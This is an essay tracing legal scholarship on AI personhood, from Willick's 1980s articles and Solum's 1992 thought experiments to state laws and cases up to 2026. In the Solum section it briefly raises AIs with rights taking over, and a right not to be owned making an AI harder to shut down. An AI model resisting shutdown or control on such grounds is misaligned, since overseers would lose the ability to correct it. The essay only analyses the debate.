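Only two works are known to cite the 1985 paper: Wein's article and, thirty years later, Harris's history of AI rights research. Citation indexes cover old conference papers and law reviews poorly, so there may be others, but there is no sign that the paper started a debate.

Wein cites Willick's paper briefly in two footnotes, neither time discussing its constitutional argument. One footnote supports a comparison between future machines and groups "such as blacks and women" that gained rights over time. It gives page 1279, where Wilks's paper begins, although Willick's ends on page 1273. The other footnote supports a remark that time will tell whether lifelike computer systems become full legal persons.

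Wein, an early reader, made more use of the 1983 article, partly to argue against Willick from his own examples. He wrote that slaves, fetuses and the dead "all share a common human essentiality", citing Willick's discussion of such cases, and pointed out that machines have no human components. Even so, Wein came close to Willick's conclusion. He thought that if computers developed true understanding, common sense and some form of consciousness, society might have to accept them as persons with rights, and he again cited the 1983 article.

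Wein also quotes Willick on responsibility. Willick wrote that if a self-programming computer deliberately killed someone, the usual questions about the insanity defense would seem to apply, whether the accused was the machine or its programmer.

Wein's subject was liability. He proposed regarding some machines as "incomplete" legal persons, which have duties but no rights. One of his examples was a program for diagnosing heart attacks in emergency rooms, which recognized 97.2 percent of them, compared with 77.7 percent for physicians. Such a program may still miss a heart attack that a doctor would have caught, but its designers were hardly careless if it does better overall. Wein wanted the law to allow suits against the machine itself in such cases. He thought constitutional protections could apply only to machines with a much higher legal status, which he did not expect them to gain soon.

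Other writers had noticed the 1983 article by 1984, when it was cited in an article that began as a keynote address to a Canadian workshop on AI and society.

Later legal scholars mostly came to the question through sources other than Willick. Solum's *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992) does not cite him. Solum writes that, as far as he knew, Christopher Stone was the first to raise the question, in a footnote to a 1972 essay on legal rights for trees. That essay appeared eleven years before Willick's first article, so Solum could have credited Stone even if he had read Willick.

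Solum's essay then became a common starting point. Allen and Widdison (1996), in *Can Computers Make Contracts?*, cite Wein on liability and Solum on whether an AI could be a trustee. Chopra and White, in *Artificial Agents*, discuss constitutional personhood through Solum and do not list Willick in their references. In 2016, *From Deep Blue to Deep Learning* introduced the legal question with Solum's essay.

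In *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, published in AI Magazine in 1986, LaChat asked whether it would be moral to try to build a machine with a personality, given that the experiment might make it suffer. He compared the machine's position with that of human subjects in medical research. Like Willick, LaChat was concerned with the machine's own interests, but he could easily have arrived at that concern independently, so the similarity is not evidence that Willick influenced him.

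### Solum's fuller analysis

Solum kept responsibility and rights apart with two thought experiments. In one, someone setting up a trust tries to make an AI the trustee, who manages property for another person's benefit. He thought the legal test should be whether the AI could do the job, and that whether it had an inner life was irrelevant here. The AI could buy insurance against its mistakes, though nobody could put it in jail. It would also have to cope with surprises. Solum imagined a trust that requires investment in Imperial Russian bonds, and a program that keeps buying them after the revolution because of their low prices.

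Willick's question becomes relevant in Solum's other thought experiment, where an AI claims constitutional rights for its own sake. Solum imagined a lawyer suing the AI's owner under the Thirteenth Amendment, which avoids the problem of state action. He then considered three objections: that an AI is not human, that it lacks something essential to a person, and that its maker should own it.

Solum gave up one of Willick's main precedents when he considered the objection that an AI is not human. He accepted that a corporation's rights may just stand in for the rights of its shareholders, so they give no positive support to rights for AI. He replied to the objection that people's idea of a person comes from a world in which every person they have met is human, and that it could change if they lived among machines with many human qualities. Refusing rights to such machines merely because this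 suits human beings reminded him of slave owners' arguments. But he admitted he had no answer to someone who says that being human is itself the deepest reason for protecting people.

He also considered the fear that AIs with rights might take over. If they were dangerous, he wrote, the solution would be not to create them. This is his weakest reply, because people may discover the danger only after they have built the machine, and a right not to be owned could then make it harder to shut down.

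Solum spent longest on what an AI might lack, namely a soul, consciousness, intentionality (the capacity of thoughts to be about something), feelings, interests and free will. He excluded souls because he thought courts in a society with many religions should not decide cases on disputed theology. He also thought courts should not use a particular idea of the good life to decide whether an AI has interests. He found it most plausible that free will means acting from conscious reasoning, and he saw no reason why an AI could not do that.

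Solum addressed consciousness by describing a trial in which the AI testifies that it is conscious. The owner's lawyer replies that it only acts as if it were, and the AI's lawyer answers that nobody can look inside another person's head either. Solum expected jurors to rely heavily on their experience of AIs outside the courtroom. If people found it natural and useful in daily life to treat AIs as having beliefs and intentions, a philosophical argument that these were not real would probably not persuade a jury.

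But he did not think behavior settled the matter. He pointed out that it would be easy to write a program that demanded emancipation under the Thirteenth Amendment, and that cognitive science might show that a convincing machine was only simulating consciousness. He thought the best evidence would be the right behavior together with underlying processes relatively similar to those of the human mind.

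Chopra and White doubted that a legal system would refuse personhood to a machine merely because of its internal design, since behavior is what matters in social life. Solum's position looks stronger now than it did in 1992. Developers train chatbots on human writing, including people's descriptions of their own feelings, so a chatbot could talk convincingly about pain whether or not it felt any. A court would therefore need to know something about how the machine worked.

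The argument that an AI's maker should own it comes from John Locke's theory that people own what they make with their labor. Solum replied that parents don't own their children. Locke explained this by saying that God, not the parents, gives children life, but Solum thought most people would reject owning children even without that explanation. He added that scientists might one day build a human being from synthesized DNA, and that this person would surely not be their property. So whether an AI can be property depends on whether it is a person, not on whether someone made it. This reply is convincing as long as there is independent evidence that the AI is a person.

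Willick's argument is a bold outline by comparison. Solum addressed objections that Willick's analogies don't resolve, including that a machine might behave exactly like a person without having any experience. Willick predicted that computers would be recognized as persons, while Solum thought nobody could answer the question until life with AI made it urgent. Solum didn't provide a test for personhood either, which Hubbard later tried to do.

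### The law in late 2026

Machines have come much closer to the ones Solum imagined. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that when they told GPT-4.5 to play a human character, people in five-minute text conversations took it for the human 73 percent of the time. Solum had a much stronger test in mind and did not think passing it should settle the legal question. Boyle thought constitutional law would very likely face hard cases about artificial beings this century. American courts have so far not recognized a computer as a constitutional person, and several legislatures have moved in the opposite direction.

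Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". North Dakota excluded AI from its general statutory definition of "person" in 2023. Utah's 2024 law forbids governmental entities to grant or recognize legal personhood in AI, animals, plants, land or bodies of water. These lists suggest that lawmakers were at least as worried about lawsuits on behalf of rivers and lakes as about computers. Idaho passed its law months before ChatGPT was released, so the law can't have been a reaction to everyday use of chatbots.

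More recent bills concentrate on AI. In September 2025 the Ohio legislator Thaddeus Claggett introduced House Bill 469, which would declare AI systems nonsentient and stop them from marrying, owning property or running companies. Missouri legislators proposed an "AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act" the same year, and in 2026 Cody Maynard filed a bill against AI personhood in Oklahoma. These bills have no legal force unless they pass, but they show some political opposition to AI personhood. Chopra and White had expected legislatures to take up the issue first, perhaps by creating a system for registering artificial persons. They may have been right that legislatures would act first, but the early laws refuse personhood instead of granting it.

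State laws of this kind do not settle the constitutional question, though they can stop a computer's lawsuit early by denying it the capacity to sue. But if a court ever accepted that a computer was a constitutional person, the computer could cite such a law as the state action needed for its case.

The best-known recent case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, concerns copyright, not constitutional rights. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register the copyright in a picture, listing his AI system as the author and himself as the owner. In March 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the Copyright Act requires a human author. It relied on provisions that make little sense for a machine, such as those that measure a copyright's length by the author's lifetime and pass rights to a surviving spouse or children. The Supreme Court read the word "person" in a similar way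 in *Roe*, but Congress could change the copyright rule by ordinary legislation. The appeals court did not decide whether the Constitution itself requires human authors. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026, which left the ruling in place without endorsing it.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* came closer to the question of constitutional rights. A Florida mother sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment protected its users' right to receive what the chatbot wrote. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the suit to continue and said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the point. Solum had noted that free speech for AI could rest on its value to human listeners. The company made this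 kind of argument, which did not require the chatbot to have any rights.

Recent scholars disagree more about future machines than about present ones. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) tentatively favors recognizing some advanced systems as persons in the way that human beings are, with basic rights that lawmakers could not remove for convenience, but accepts that treating AI as property was adequate for the systems of 2025. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) argues that neither the instrumental nor the inherent rationale is strong enough yet to justify personhood for AI, and that existing law can handle gaps in accountability in the short term. This second position fits the present evidence better because nobody has shown that an AI system has the inner life that Solum thought relevant, though better evidence about how these systems work could change that.

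In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Joel Leibo and colleagues (2025) try to avoid the question of consciousness by treating personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can take apart. A legislature could, for example, let courts sanction an AI without giving it all the rights and responsibilities of a human being. This is a practical way to approach Willick's question of "how many rights" a computer should have, but it drops his main reason for asking, which was that a machine equal to a human being would deserve equal treatment.
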